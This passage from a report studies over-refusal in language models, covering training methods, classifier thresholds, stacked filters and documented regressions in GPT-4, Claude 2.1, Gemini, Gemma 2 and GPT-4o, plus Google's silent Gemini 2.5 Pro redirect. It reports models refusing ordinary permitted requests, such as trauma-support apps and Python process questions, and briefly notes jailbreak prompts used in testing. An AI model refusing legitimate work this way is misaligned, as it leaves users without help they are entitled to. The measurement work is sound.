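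Chen and colleagues also varied the weight on harmful examples. Raising it from half to full increased Llama 2 7B's safe responses on JailbreakBench from 86% to 96%. Refusals of OKTest, another set of harmless prompts, rose from 3.3% to 7.7%, and refusals of OR-Bench-Hard rose from 31.4% to 34.0%. XSTest refusals stayed at 10.2%. A provider might reasonably accept that tradeoff, but it would miss the added refusals if it tested only on XSTest.

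The researchers' method, GOAL, is designed to avoid this trade-off. It takes the gradients from alarming but harmless examples and removes the parts that lie along the ten main directions of the harmful examples' gradients. It also trains the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. With GOAL, Llama 2 7B answered 77.0% of OR-Bench-Hard and Gemma 7B answered 70.1%, with little or no loss of safety. Removing ten random directions instead made Llama 2 7B refuse more than ordinary training did, so the choice of directions matters. The newer Qwen3-8B already answered 84.4% of OR-Bench-Hard, so GOAL raised its score only to 86.1%. All the models had 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not carry over to much larger commercial models.

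### What targeted examples repair

A simpler repair is to add better examples. Zhang and colleagues built FalseReject partly as a training set. Its answers help with the safe reading of a question and explain what would be unsafe. They trained five small base models on 12,000 general examples, with and without about 1,300 more from FalseReject. Adding the FalseReject examples raised the share of FalseReject test questions that the models answered usefully from 57–70% to 96–99%, while refusals of harmful requests changed little.

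The repair worked less well on questions from outside FalseReject. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 57.4% to 98.8% on FalseReject's own test, but only from 44.6% to 64.7% on OR-Bench-Hard. Zhang and colleagues also counted safe partial answers as useful, so some of the gain probably came from replacing refusals with cautious answers, which is still an improvement for most users.

Examples work best when they closely resemble the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 of their rewritten requests, each paired with a helpful answer. Refusals of maths problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%, and refusals of SQL requests from 99.1% to 5.4%. On OR-Bench-Hard they fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, still far above the 16.8% before any safety training. But the share of harmful requests that got past the model's refusals on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

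This suggests a likely way for an update to go wrong. If a provider adds hundreds of refusals about poisons to the training data but no answers to harmless questions about toxicology, the model may start refusing toxicologists' harmless questions, no matter how much general helpfulness data it is also trained on. Its results on an evaluation built from everyday questions could still look fine.

Low over-refusal on its own doesn't show that safety training went well. Zhang and colleagues trained another version of Llama 3 8B on general reasoning problems, without FalseReject. It gave useful answers to 97.3% of the harmless questions but responded safely to only 17.1% of a standard set of harmful requests. A safety update to such a model could make it refuse far more often and still be a clear improvement.

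### Moving a classifier's threshold

A provider can also raise refusals without touching the model, by lowering the threshold, the score above which a safety classifier blocks a request. Suppose that harmless requests have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0, harmful ones have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. These distributions are invented for illustration. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful, and the provider lowers the threshold from 2 to 1:

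| | Threshold 2 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests missed | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Harmful requests caught | 841 | 977 |
| Harmless requests blocked, number | about 22,700 | about 158,500 |

The lower threshold raises the share of harmful requests caught and the share of harmless requests blocked by about the same amount. Because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, it catches about 136 more harmful requests but blocks about 136,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 for each additional harmful request caught.

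As the threshold falls, the number of harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one also rises. Lowering it from 2.0 to 1.9 blocks about 260 harmless requests for each additional harmful one, while lowering it from 1.1 to 1.0 blocks about 3,800. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the harmful requests could lead to. It would be absurd to accept thousands of false positives to stop one rude joke, but a provider might accept them to stop one person from developing a biological weapon. Anthropic used this reasoning for the safety margin it applied to Fable 5.

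Retraining a classifier can have the same effect by accident. If the new version scores every request one point higher and the provider leaves the threshold at 2, the filter blocks the same requests as the old version would with a threshold of 1. So a provider can truthfully report that it did not change the threshold even though its filter now blocks seven times as many harmless requests.

A more accurate classifier avoids much of the tradeoff between missing harmful requests and blocking harmless ones. If harmful requests had a mean score of 4 instead of 3, a threshold of 2 would miss only 2.3% of them and still block only 2.3% of harmless ones. But building such a classifier is much harder than changing a threshold, so changing the threshold is tempting when a provider is in a hurry.

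### Stacked filters

Many services check a request more than once. One filter may check the request, another may check the answer, and the model itself can still refuse. A harmless request has to pass all of these checks to get an answer.

If three checks each stop 2% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they stop 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The total is 2% if they all stop the same requests and 6% if their mistakes never overlap. A team that adds a check with a 2% false-positive rate therefore has to test the whole system to find out how much over-refusal will rise.

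In Jordan's test of Claude Opus 5, the classifier and the model together stopped 23.6% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Removing the classifier wouldn't necessarily lower this to the model's own 6.2%, because the model might refuse some of the prompts the classifier had stopped first.

Stacking filters can still be better than making one filter stricter. In the threshold example, two stacked filters set at 2 would miss 2.5% of harmful requests and block 4.5% of harmless ones if their mistakes were unrelated. A single filter set at 1 misses almost as many harmful requests but blocks 15.9% of harmless ones. Real stacked filters probably perform worse than the example, because developers often train them on similar examples and they make similar mistakes.

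### An old instruction and a new model

Developers often write instructions for one model and keep them when they switch to another. Suppose that a pharmacy's chatbot has the instruction "Do not discuss medication". The old model declines questions about doses but still tells customers when they can collect a prescription. A new model that follows instructions more literally might refuse both. Nobody changed the instruction, and the new model might even refuse less than the old one without it. With invented refusal rates for harmless questions:

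| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 3% | 4% |
| New model | 1% | 12% |

A provider that tested only the model without the instruction would see refusals fall by two-thirds, while the pharmacy would see them triple. Testing all four combinations of model and instruction separates their effects. The coding-assistant dispute of early 2026 raised a similar question about whether refusals came from the model or from a standing reminder about malware.

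There is good evidence that text placed before a request can change refusals without retraining. Kim and Kim gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B five sample exchanges to imitate, two of them about safety. The model answered 52% of XSTest's safe questions when the safety samples contained a stock refusal and an explanation, and 81% when they contained only the explanation. The experiment used samples rather than instructions and did not compare old and new models, so it supports only part of the pharmacy story.

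### Routing to a stricter model

A service can refuse more requests without changing any model if it sends more requests to a stricter one. Refusal rates differ enough between models for this to matter, and larger models don't reliably refuse less. Using a simple count of compliance versus refusal, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B refused 21.6% of the FalseReject questions, while the far larger Llama 3.1 405B refused 43.7%.

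If a service used the small model for everything and then began sending a random fifth of these questions to the large one, refusals would rise to about 26%. But routers don't choose at random, and one that picks out sensitive conversations, as ChatGPT's safety routing does, may send a stricter model the harmless requests that model is most likely to refuse.

### What refusals reveal about their cause

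An outsider can learn little about what caused a refusal from a single example. If the refusal comes with a classifier's marker, the outsider can tell that the classifier produced it. A refusal in the model's own words could come from training, an instruction or a different model served under the same name. Even a pattern of refusals around the word "kill" doesn't identify the cause, because classifiers are trained models too and may learn the same mistaken associations.

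Comparing refusals before and after the update is more informative. Lowering a threshold or adding a filter can block more requests but can't unblock any. In the earlier 250-prompt example, if repeated runs confirmed that the model now answers four prompts it used to refuse, a lower threshold couldn't be the whole explanation. Finding only new refusals would be weaker evidence for a lower threshold or an added filter, because retraining can also have that effect.

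Comparing versions of the service can also help identify the cause. If refusals rise sharply in the chat app but not through the API, the cause is unlikely to be the model's weights and more likely to be the app's instructions, filters or routing. If refusals rise sharply for a snapshot that the provider hasn't changed, the cause is probably in the system around the model.

Outsiders can't distinguish a lower threshold from a classifier that scores everything higher, however many refusals they collect, because both produce the same blocks. They also can't tell whether the provider expected those blocks or what the blocks prevented. In the threshold example, users would complain about some of the 136,000 extra harmless requests that were blocked, but only the provider could find out about the 136 harmful ones.

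## Which new versions refused more than the ones they replaced?

While a provider keeps an old version available beside a new one, outsiders can send both the same questions and compare the replies. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. It tested them on eight tasks, from identifying prime numbers to answering medical exam questions, and found large changes in both directions. Two of the tasks used questions that a model might refuse, and the June version of GPT-4 answered far fewer of both kinds than the March version did.

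### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Researchers put together 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly, and labelled every reply by hand. The March version of GPT-4 answered 21 directly and the June version answered 5, a difference too large to put down to chance. The new refusals were correct, so they aren't evidence of over-refusal.

The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer, and another of their results is consistent with that. When they put the same questions inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 78% in the older version to 31% in the newer one.

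GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction, answering 8 of the sensitive questions in June, up from 2. The difference is only six questions, so it could well be chance. With the jailbreak, both versions of GPT-3.5 answered directly almost every time.

GPT-4's replies to the sensitive questions also shrank, from more than 600 characters on average to about 140. In one example, the March version gave a paragraph of reasons for refusing, while the June version gave a one-line apology. In Kim and Kim's experiments, small models trained on stock refusals refused more harmless questions than models trained on explanations. If OpenAI made a similar change to GPT-4's training, it could have made GPT-4 refuse more harmless questions too, but this is speculation.

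The other task is better evidence about harmless questions. The researchers took 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls and told the models to pick the best single option. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June, so at least 1,137 questions, about three-quarters of the set, were answered in March but not in June. When asked about the future importance of the United States in the world, the March version chose an option, while the June version replied that the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

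Randomness can't explain GPT-4's 75-point drop. When the researchers repeated the survey on GPT-3.5, the March version gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% of the questions and the June version to 7.0%, while 27% of the model's opinions changed between the two versions. They didn't run these checks on GPT-4, but its answers would have had to be far more erratic than GPT-3.5's for noise to produce the drop.

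Whether the missing answers were over-refusals depends on what OpenAI wanted. A company may reasonably prefer its chatbot to stay out of political arguments, and a reply about having no personal opinions seems more likely to reflect a policy than an accident. But GPT-3.5 still answered almost every question in June, so if OpenAI had a policy against giving opinions, it apparently applied that policy to only one of the two models.

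Chen and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general. When they asked it to answer the sensitive questions without saying "sorry" or "as an AI model", it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. On this view, GPT-4 overlooked the instruction to pick an option just as it overlooked the instruction not to apologise. This may be partly right, but it doesn't fit the example about the United States very well, because the June version gave a reason for not choosing, which looks more like a refusal than an oversight.

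The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to the study by arguing that a change in a model's behaviour doesn't mean it has lost an ability. In the coding task, for example, the researchers gave the models 50 easy programming problems and asked for code only. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version added formatting marks around its code. With those marks removed, 70% of the June answers passed, so GPT-4 had become better at writing code even though it didn't follow the requested format.

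Likewise, the June version of GPT-4 could presumably still have picked an option in an opinion poll. The objection is a good one against the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but it makes little difference to the evidence on refusals, because refusing is a behaviour. A developer who used GPT-4 to fill in surveys would have lost most of the answers whether or not the model could still give them.

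### A larger test of harmless prompts

Opinion polls are an unusual use of a chatbot, but *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models, including several versions from the same families, on a much wider range of harmless prompts. Later researchers have used its hard set, OR-Bench-Hard, to measure over-refusal, and the way the set was built affects how to read the results.

The researchers used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, to write harmful requests in ten categories such as violence and privacy. Mixtral then rewrote each one as five requests that sounded risky but were meant to be safe. In one example they gave it to imitate, a question about breaking into a house became a question from someone who had lost their keys.

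Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe, and the about 80,000 that passed make up the full set. The hard set is a random sample of roughly 1,000 of these that at least three large models had refused. The researchers also collected 600 harmful requests to check whether models that refused less had simply become less safe.

| Version | Full set refused | Hard set refused | Harmful requests answered |
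|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 34.7% | 57.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 2.4% | 38.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.9% | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | 52.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 91.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.2% | 9.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 88.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 4.9% | 26.3% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | 80.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o, original | – | 6.7% | 15.1% |
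| GPT-4o, August 2024 | – | 13.0% | 14.0% |

The GPT-3.5 results are consistent with the earlier study. Between March and June 2023, GPT-3.5's refusal rate for harmless prompts in the full set fell from 34.7% to 2.4%. Over the same three months, GPT-4 stopped answering most opinion questions. ChatGPT users could therefore have correctly reported opposite changes that summer, depending on which model they used.

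Most families in the test refused less with each generation. Llama 2 70B refused 96.0% of the hard set, Llama 3 70B 37.7% and Llama 3.1 70B 3.0%. Some of the improvement came with a loss of safety. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89 across all models). The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, for example, refused few harmless prompts but answered more than a third of the harmful ones.

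Google's models were the main exception to the trend toward fewer refusals, and the August version of GPT-4o also refused more than the original. The table includes Claude 2.1's successor but not its predecessor, so we can't use it to tell whether Claude 2.1 refused more than the version it replaced.

### Claude 2.1

Claude 2.1 drew complaints in 2023 for refusing ordinary requests. Cui and colleagues cite a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, titled "Claude 2.1 Refuses to kill a Python process". Killing a process means stopping a program.

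Anthropic later confirmed that Claude 2.1 refused too much. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which Anthropic published with the next generation of models in March 2024, reported that Claude 2.1 had refused 35.1% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 9% for Claude 3 Opus. In one example, Claude 2.1 declined on ethical grounds to help with a science-fiction novel, while Claude 3 Opus supplied an outline.

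Anthropic also used customer feedback to build a test from harmless requests that Claude 2.1 had tended to refuse. Almost any other model would have done better on this test because it was made of Claude 2.1's failures. The XSTest result is more convincing because outside researchers wrote the questions.

It is harder to show that Claude 2.1 refused more than Claude 2, the version it replaced. Anthropic compares the 35.1% with Claude 3 Opus's rate but gives no rate for Claude 2, and Cui and colleagues did not test Claude 2. The evidence for a regression is therefore mostly the complaints and Anthropic's decision to build a test around Claude 2.1 in particular. Neither is very strong evidence, because customers complain about the version they are using, so Anthropic would have collected Claude 2.1's failures even if Claude 2 had been just as bad.

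If refusals did rise, the model's training may not have been the only cause. Anthropic says that when its automated systems flagged a request as breaking its rules, they triggered an instruction telling the model to respond more cautiously, and blocked the request outright only in severe cases. Claude could therefore have refused a wrongly flagged request in its own words, with no sign that the request had been flagged. If Anthropic had made the flagging stricter between two versions of Claude, the newer one would have seemed more likely to refuse, even if training had left both equally likely to.

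Anthropic was right that Claude 3 refused less than before. On the full OR-Bench set, refusals fell from 52.9% with Claude 2.1 to 9.0% with Claude 3 Opus and about 21% with the two smaller Claude 3 models. But Claude 3 Opus still refused 91.0% of the hard set, so Cui and colleagues rank Claude 3 among the models that refuse too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered the hard-set rate to 43.8%.

The extra refusals added little protection, at least on this test. Claude 2.1 answered none of the 600 harmful requests, and Claude 3 Opus answered about 11. Claude 3 Opus also refused roughly 35,000 fewer of the 80,000 harmless requests. Those 11 or so answers could still matter a great deal if the requests were dangerous enough, but most were in the sexual content category.

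### Gemini 1.5

Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88.0% of the hard set, up from 9.7% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, the largest rise in the OR-Bench results. Refusals rose steeply in all ten categories, including from 4.0% to 92.4% for privacy. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same generation, refused 84.2% of the hard set.

Randomness in the replies is an unlikely explanation. Cui and colleagues set the temperature to zero for these tests. When they tried other temperatures on two different models, refusal rates changed by no more than about two percentage points.

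The hard set is a bigger problem, because its prompts were selected partly by whether Gemini 1.5 Pro refused them, but not by whether Gemini 1.0 Pro did. A prompt that Gemini 1.5 Pro refused needed only two more refusals from other models to be included, while one that only Gemini 1.0 Pro refused had little chance of being included.

The three sizes of Llama 2 give some idea of how much helping to select the hard prompts affects a model's refusal rate on them. Only the 70B model helped. On the full set it refused the least, at 13.9%, compared with 14.9% for the 13B model and 16.5% for the 7B model. On the hard set it refused the most, at 96.0%, compared with 91.0% and 87.4%. So taking part in the selection can reverse the order of similar models. From the full set to the hard set, the 70B model's rate rose about 6 points more than the 13B model's and 11 points more than the 7B model's, which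 is still far less than the gap between the two Geminis.

The selection affects the absolute numbers much more. Claude 3 Opus also helped to choose the prompts, and it refused 91.0% of the hard set but only 9.0% of the full set. If Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same pattern, it would have refused about 9% of the full set, compared with 5.2% for Gemini 1.0 Pro. That would still be a regression, but users would notice it far less than a jump from 9.7% to 88.0%. The comparison with Claude is only a rough guide, because models with similar scores on difficult prompts can differ on easier ones.

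Some of the hard prompts were probably not harmless. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the requests that passed the vote could still be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that is around 1,440 requests, more than the hard set contains. Models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so choosing the most refused requests would have concentrated the harmful ones that passed the vote in the hard set. The researchers acknowledge that the hard set may include harmful or debatable prompts.

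Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the three models that voted on whether the prompts were safe. A prompt needed only two votes to count as safe, so Gemini may have voted against some of the prompts it later refused. But its votes matched GPT-4 Turbo's on 83% of prompts, so it probably refused many that it had itself classified as safe.

Gemini 1.0 Pro may have refused more often than its 9.7% rate on the hard set suggests. To check their method of counting refusals, the researchers ran two judges on samples of replies, and one of them, GPT-4, counted 37% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's replies as refusals. The other models' sample rates were much closer to their hard-set rates. Even if the older Gemini's rate was 37%, the newer model's rate would be more than twice as high.

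Gemini 1.5 Pro very likely refused more often than Gemini 1.0 Pro, but we don't know how much more often it refused ordinary users. The researchers connect the increase with safety, since Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 21.3% of the harmful requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 0.6%. They used Google's public API, so the change could have come from the model's training or from a filter in front of it.

A score that combines harmless and harmful requests would barely show the change. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page ranks 26 models on a small sample of 150 harmless and 150 harmful prompts, counting helpful answers to the harmless prompts and refusals of the harmful ones as correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro scores 0.70 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 0.65, which looks like a slight decline. A model that refused everything or answered everything would score 0.5, which is also Claude 2.1's score.

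### Gemma 2

Gemma is a family of smaller models that Google releases for others to run themselves. Anyone can keep the old and new versions and rerun a test years later, and the model has no hosted filter unless the user adds one. This makes it easier to attribute a rise in refusals to the model itself.

On the hard set of OR-Bench, Gemma 7B refused 26.3% of prompts and Gemma 2 9B refused 80.0%. Cui and colleagues used neither model to choose the prompts, but the percentages suggest that they tested the two models on different versions of the set. On harassment prompts, Gemma 7B's 36.1% corresponds to 17 refusals out of 47, while Gemma 2 9B's 78.0% corresponds to 32 out of 41. The other categories also seem to have shrunk, by about a quarter at most.

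This could not have produced the whole rise if the researchers made the second edition by removing prompts from the first. Even if they had dropped a quarter of the prompts and Gemma 7B had refused none of those, its refusal rate on the rest would have been about 35%, far below 80.0%.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) also found a rise in refusals, but it used persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person. It tested 16 open models with 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability. The models did three simple tasks: judging whether one sentence follows logically from another, rating how polite a text was, and rating how offensive a text was.

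| Model | Logic | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2B | 0% | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.07% | 0.72% | 2.20% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05% | 7.71% | 13.18% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 2.02% | 3.80% |

The offensiveness task had about 47,000 prompts, so Gemma 7B refused roughly 90 of them and Gemma 2 9B roughly 6,200. The prompts aren't fully independent because they include ten variations of each text, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The refusal rate also rose between the two 2B models, though much less, and they are the fairest comparison because they have the same nominal size.

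The personas turned out to be responsible for nearly all of the refusals. For the offensiveness task, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also ran the prompts without a persona:

| | Without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 7B | about 0% | 0.19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.03% | 13.18% |

The same thing happened with the invented pharmacy chatbot, whose instruction caused trouble only after the switch to a new model. A developer who compared the two Gemmas without a persona would have seen almost no difference, even though about one request in eight would have stopped working in a product that used personas.

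Refusal rates also varied by persona. Across the Gemma 2 models and the two rating tasks, the refusal rate averaged 9.37% with a Black persona and 5.92% with a white one. Across all 16 models, personas such as "woman" and "Christian" caused far fewer refusals than these two. The researchers suggest that biases in the models' safety training may be the cause, which is plausible, but they didn't examine that training.

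The first Gemma models did the same task under the same instructions with hardly any refusals. The request was only to put a number on a piece of text, and a safe answer was clearly possible. Still, some of the new versions' refusals were arguably reasonable. A model that declines to guess how a Black person would rate an insult may be avoiding a stereotype. Another type of refusal was the reply that an AI has no personal opinions, which GPT-4 also gave in 2023.

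The study counted refusals by looking for typical openings such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so if the first Gemma models tended to refuse in other words, it would have missed those refusals and exaggerated the rise. This is less of a worry because OR-Bench, which used GPT-4 to read the replies to its hard set, also found many more refusals from Gemma 2. Among these version pairs, the evidence for a regression is strongest for Gemma 2.

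In other model families in the persona study, newer versions refused less often. Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the offensiveness prompts, Llama 3 8B refused 23.45%, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 6.12%. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 17.27%, and Qwen 2.5 32B refused none.

### GPT-4o and Qwen Omni

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o refused 13.0% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, almost twice the original version's 6.7%. Safety seems to have improved little, since the new version answered 14.0% of harmful requests, down from 15.1%.

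The two versions appear to have been tested on different editions of the hard set, as the Gemmas were. If the second edition was again the first with up to a quarter of the prompts removed, the original GPT-4o could have refused at most about 9% of the remaining prompts. The rise would then be smaller than it looks but probably still real.

Refusals about doubled for prompts on privacy (10.6% to 22.6%), violence (8.1% to 16.7%) and illegal activity (6.5% to 13.7%), but stayed about the same for deception and fell slightly for harassment. A developer whose users asked about privacy had more reason to notice the update than the overall rate suggests.

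OpenAI redirected the alias gpt-4o to the August version, so developers who used the alias got this update without choosing it. Someone who noticed more refusals could have found the cause by running both snapshots, but only after realising that the alias pointed to a new version.

The evidence of a regression in Alibaba's models is weak. In the study by Ford and colleagues, human raters labeled replies to the 726 prompts as outright refusals in 31.1% of ratings for Qwen VL Plus and about 40% for Qwen Omni.

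These are shares of ratings, not replies, and several people rated each reply. The raters also changed, with 17 people rating the older models and 12 rating the newer ones. If the second group was quicker to call a reply a refusal, the rate would have risen without any change in the models. But the second group recorded far fewer refusals from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than the first group had from their predecessors, so it did not report more refusals for every new model.

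The difference between the two Qwen models was not statistically significant in the researchers' analysis, which allowed for differences between raters and prompts. The p-value was 0.67 after a strict correction for comparing all 28 possible pairs of the eight models, but would have been about 0.02 without it.

Neither figure is quite right for judging an update. Qwen stands out because, of the four pairs of old and new models, it was the only one whose refusals rose. Correcting for four comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the rise could be real or due to chance.

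Most of the prompts deserved a refusal, but a few look harmless. One asked for five ways to challenge the statement that a cash machine is the safest in the world. If Qwen VL Plus answered that prompt and Qwen Omni refused it, that would be the kind of negative flip that matters here, but the overall rates don't separate such prompts from requests for help with crimes.

### The version pairs compared

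The table gives refusal rates. For GPT-4, these are 100% minus the response rates reported in the 2023 study. A dash in the last column means none of these tests covered a later version.

| Old and new version | Test | Old rate | New rate | Suggested cause | Did a later version undo it? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| GPT-4, March to June 2023 | 1,506 opinion-poll questions | 2.4% | 77.9% | Researchers suggest weaker instruction-following; possibly intended | – |
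| GPT-4, March to June 2023 | 100 sensitive questions, where refusing was correct | 79% | 95% | Researchers suspect a stronger safety layer | – |
| Claude 2 to Claude 2.1 | XSTest | Not stated | 35.1% | None specific to this update | Largely: Claude 3 Opus refused 9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro to 1.5 Pro | OR-Bench, hard set | 9.7% | 88.0% | Researchers link it to greater safety | – |
| Gemma 7B to Gemma 2 9B | OR-Bench, hard set, probably different editions | 26.3% | 80.0% | None given | – |
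| Gemma 7B to Gemma 2 9B | Rating politeness with a persona | 0.03% | 7.71% | Researchers suggest biased safety training | – |
| Gemma 7B to Gemma 2 9B | Rating offensiveness with a persona | 0.19% | 13.18% | Researchers suggest biased safety training | – |
| GPT-4o, original to August 2024 | OR-Bench, hard set, probably different editions | 6.7% | 13.0% | None given | – |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 726 prompts seeking harmful answers | 31.1% | about 40% | None given | – |

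## What happens when a hosted model changes without notice?

In May 2025, Google began answering requests for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on its main API with the May version, which made it harder for users to compare versions. The app for trauma survivors stopped working the same week.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025

The March version was a preview, which means Google was still testing it and could change or withdraw it without notice. Its name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, included its date. On 6 May, Google released a second preview, 05-06, a couple of weeks ahead of schedule. Kilpatrick (2025), a Google product manager, wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that it was better at programming, especially building websites. Near the end of the post, he added that the old name now pointed to the new version, so developers didn't need to do anything.

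Google therefore disclosed the switch the same day but gave no advance warning, so this was a silent update. The disclosure was also easy to miss. Willison (2025), a programmer who helped create the web framework Django, admitted in a blog post also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that he had rushed to support the new name in his own software before reading as far as the disclosure. He disliked that a name with a clear date could suddenly lead to a different model.

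The redirect is clear from the API's replies, which include the name of the model that produced them. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, the main protest thread on Google's developer forum, a developer posted a reply labelled 05-06 that his app received after requesting 03-25. Anyone who recorded that label could have spotted the change immediately, but many developers had no reason to look. One of them spent hours searching for a mistake in their own code, according to a later post in the same thread.

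The rise in refusals is harder to establish. Techzine reports that Jack Darcy, from Brisbane, developed the survivors' app, and that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used his software. Darcy said the new version refused even general mental health support, and that some users got stuck in the middle of intake interviews with clients. He also said that users of InnerPiece, another developer's app for people with PTSD or a history of abuse, were now told that their experiences were too explicit. If that is right, a fault in Darcy's own code is a less likely explanation, but both reports come from Darcy, and neither includes prompts that other people could run.

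Most of the other developers in the protest thread complained about different problems, such as slow replies, ignored instructions and answers that broke off. Some answers broke off because the new version used more of its output allowance on hidden reasoning. One developer got an app working again by raising the limit from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000. An empty or unfinished reply in May 2025 was therefore weak evidence of a safety block.

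### Why turning off the filters didn't help

Darcy's complaint that Gemini refused with every filter disabled may sound like a broken setting. But Gemini has three kinds of safeguard, and developers control only one of them:

| Safeguard | Can the developer turn it off? | What the developer gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable filters, for example for harassment or sexually explicit content | Yes | No text, with a code for the reason |
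| Fixed filters, for example against child sexual abuse material | No | No text, with a code for the reason |
| Refusals that the model learned in training | No | A refusal in the model's own words |

Developers choose the threshold for each adjustable filter. The filter scores how likely a text is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be, so even a mild phrase can be blocked, as a reply in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro and FlashThink limitations* explains. Google's developer page *Safety settings* now describes these filters as off by default because the model is already safe enough for most uses. Turning them all off may therefore change nothing.

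Developers cannot turn off the fixed filters. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these filters cover. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the equivalent guide for its cloud platform, adds personally identifiable information, which a report to the police would usually contain.

The form of the refusals is the best clue to what stopped Darcy's app. His post, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, describes hollow boilerplate and replies along the lines of "I can't help with that", whereas a filter would have removed the text. The new version had therefore probably learned in training to refuse such material, and the filter settings could have been working correctly.

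This is only an inference, and a filter may have changed too. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a user who otherwise defended the new version said the filter for sexual content in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, now behaved differently.

### Google's response

Darcy wrote that he had met Google staff several times and was arranging a contract worth five figures a month. Even so, he apparently got no explanation before he went public, and Google didn't give the press one either.

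The protest thread's title was later changed to note that Google had formally responded after eight days. A user wrote afterwards that Google still hadn't clarified what the dates in its model names meant or whether developers could rely on them. Requests to the main API for the March version still went to the May version.

The March version remained available elsewhere for a while. On 7 May, a developer found that a free experimental version was still the March model, according to *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025). Google soon paused free access, citing high demand. Other developers then found the March version on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, as one of them reported in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. They no longer trusted the model name shown on a reply, so they fixed the random seed, set the temperature to zero and compared the text,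 token counts and token probabilities. Requests using the March and May names returned completely different results, while those using the March name matched the experimental version.

This gave Darcy a possible way to restore his app and let developers test both versions with the same fictional survivor accounts. A few dozen accounts would have been enough to detect a change as large as the one he described.

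A customer wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* that they had received an email saying Google would discontinue the May version on 19 June. A reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* said that requests for that version later went to the finished gemini-2.5-pro. Another forum user recalled that the March version was due to disappear by 15 July.

When Google announced the June version that led to the finished model, it said it had acted on feedback about style and structure. Darcy had complained about refusals, and it is unclear whether the June version handled survivors' accounts any better. Within about six weeks, Google replaced the model that had caused the trouble, but that isn't evidence that it fixed the regression.

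### Was the date a promise?

Developers disagreed about whether Google had done anything wrong. Several, including one who commented under Darcy's post, pointed out that previews were never meant for real products. This was a fair warning to developers, but it was little help to the survivors.

The user who started the protest thread accepted that previews change, but argued that a date in a name makes sense only if the name always refers to the same version. They knew of no earlier case in which Google had redirected a dated name. Researchers also relied on those dates, and any who tested "03-25" on the main API after 6 May and published the results would have attributed them to the wrong model.

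Google had not promised to keep the March version unchanged, so it was strictly an alias, though it looked like a snapshot. Google could easily have given a week's notice, which would have let Darcy discover the problem before his users did. One developer argued that even switching the old version off would have been better than redirecting it, because the failure would have been obvious.

### AI Studio in March 2026

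Around 10 March 2026, AI Studio users began to complain that Google had tightened its filters. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a fiction writer said that a block used to cut a reply short and leave the earlier text on the screen, but now made the whole reply disappear. Others said the filters also blocked far more than before, including scenes in which characters were angry, afraid or crying.

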